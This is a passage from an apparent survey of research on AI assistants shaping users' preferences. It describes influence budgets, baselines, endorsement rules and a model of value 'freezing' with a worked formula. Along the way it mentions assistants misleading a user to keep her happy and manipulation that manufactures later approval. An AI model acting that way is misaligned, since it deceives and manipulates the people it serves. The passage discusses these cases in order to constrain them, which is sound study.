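These rules would let an assistant correct Ruth's false belief about farming, even if the correction changed what she wanted to eat, but would not let it mislead her to keep her happy. The rule against inner conflict resembles the aim of a repair procedure, but it is only one of the five rules. The endorsement rule depends on whether Ruth approves of the change after it has happened. Successful manipulation may have produced that approval by then, so the other rules have to cover that case.

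The limit on influence applies both at each step and in total. At each step, the assistant measures the distance between Ruth's expected preferences with its help and her expected preferences under the baseline. That distance must stay below a fixed maximum, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay below B. Suppose a cookbook that the assistant recommends makes Ruth's concern for animals 0.05 higher than it would have been. If the difference lasts 20 months, it adds 1 to the total, as much as a difference of 0.5 that lasts two months. The rule therefore penalises a change more the longer it lasts, even if Ruth is glad of it. Because the rule compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to raise her concern a lot or lower it by the same amount would have no measured influence.

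The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They leave the choice open, and expect the problem to be harder with many users, whose preferences affect one another.

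### Freezing values is also an influence

By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone whenever her preferences develop differently than they would have without it. An assistant can therefore influence Ruth even if it only learns her values and serves them as they are. For example, its steady supply of beef recipes could keep her eating meat when she would otherwise have become a vegetarian.

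Tomašev and colleagues calculate how strong this effect could be. In their model, an assistant's picture of its user is a running average of her past values, and it pulls her towards that picture. Meanwhile, the values that suit her surroundings move at a constant speed v, and she tries to follow them. Leaving other people out, she ends up behind by

v × (α + λ)/(λ × L),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and L is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. With their default settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and L = 0.05), she is 0.08 behind, compared with 0.04 if the assistant has no pull. If it updates its picture five times as fast, the gap shrinks to 0.048.

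Assistants can slow a whole society if institutions follow people's values. Suppose institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from their surroundings. Compared with a society whose institutions don't wait for people, this society changes half as fast without the assistants' pull and a third as fast with the default pull.

Friends can keep people from the values that suit them best, too. If a value of 1 best suits one of two connected people and −1 best suits the other, and social influence is as strong as learning, they settle at 1/3 and −1/3. Tomašev and colleagues find that giving every assistant the same principles can also make different groups more alike, even when people have little influence on one another.

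They propose adaptive alignment, in which an assistant loosens its pull when its user's values no longer fit her surroundings and updates its picture of her more quickly. This lets Ruth change when her circumstances do and forbids the assistant to hold her to an outdated picture of her. Both adjustments matter because if the assistant only loosens its pull, its picture stays out of date, and it pulls her back toward that picture once the pull returns to normal.

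The case against freezing is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the model defines people's success by how well their values fit their surroundings. An assistant that pulls them towards their past values is therefore bound to do harm when the surroundings change. Suppose a government begins to persecute a minority, and life becomes easier for people who approve. Approval would count as successful adaptation in the model, and an adaptive assistant would pull its users less strongly towards their old objections. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish adaptive from harmful drift, and that attachment to older values may sometimes protect people. To tell adaptive drift from harmful drift, an assistant would need to know more than how far its user's values are from those around her. Ammann's test would at least require it to check whether she could refuse the change.
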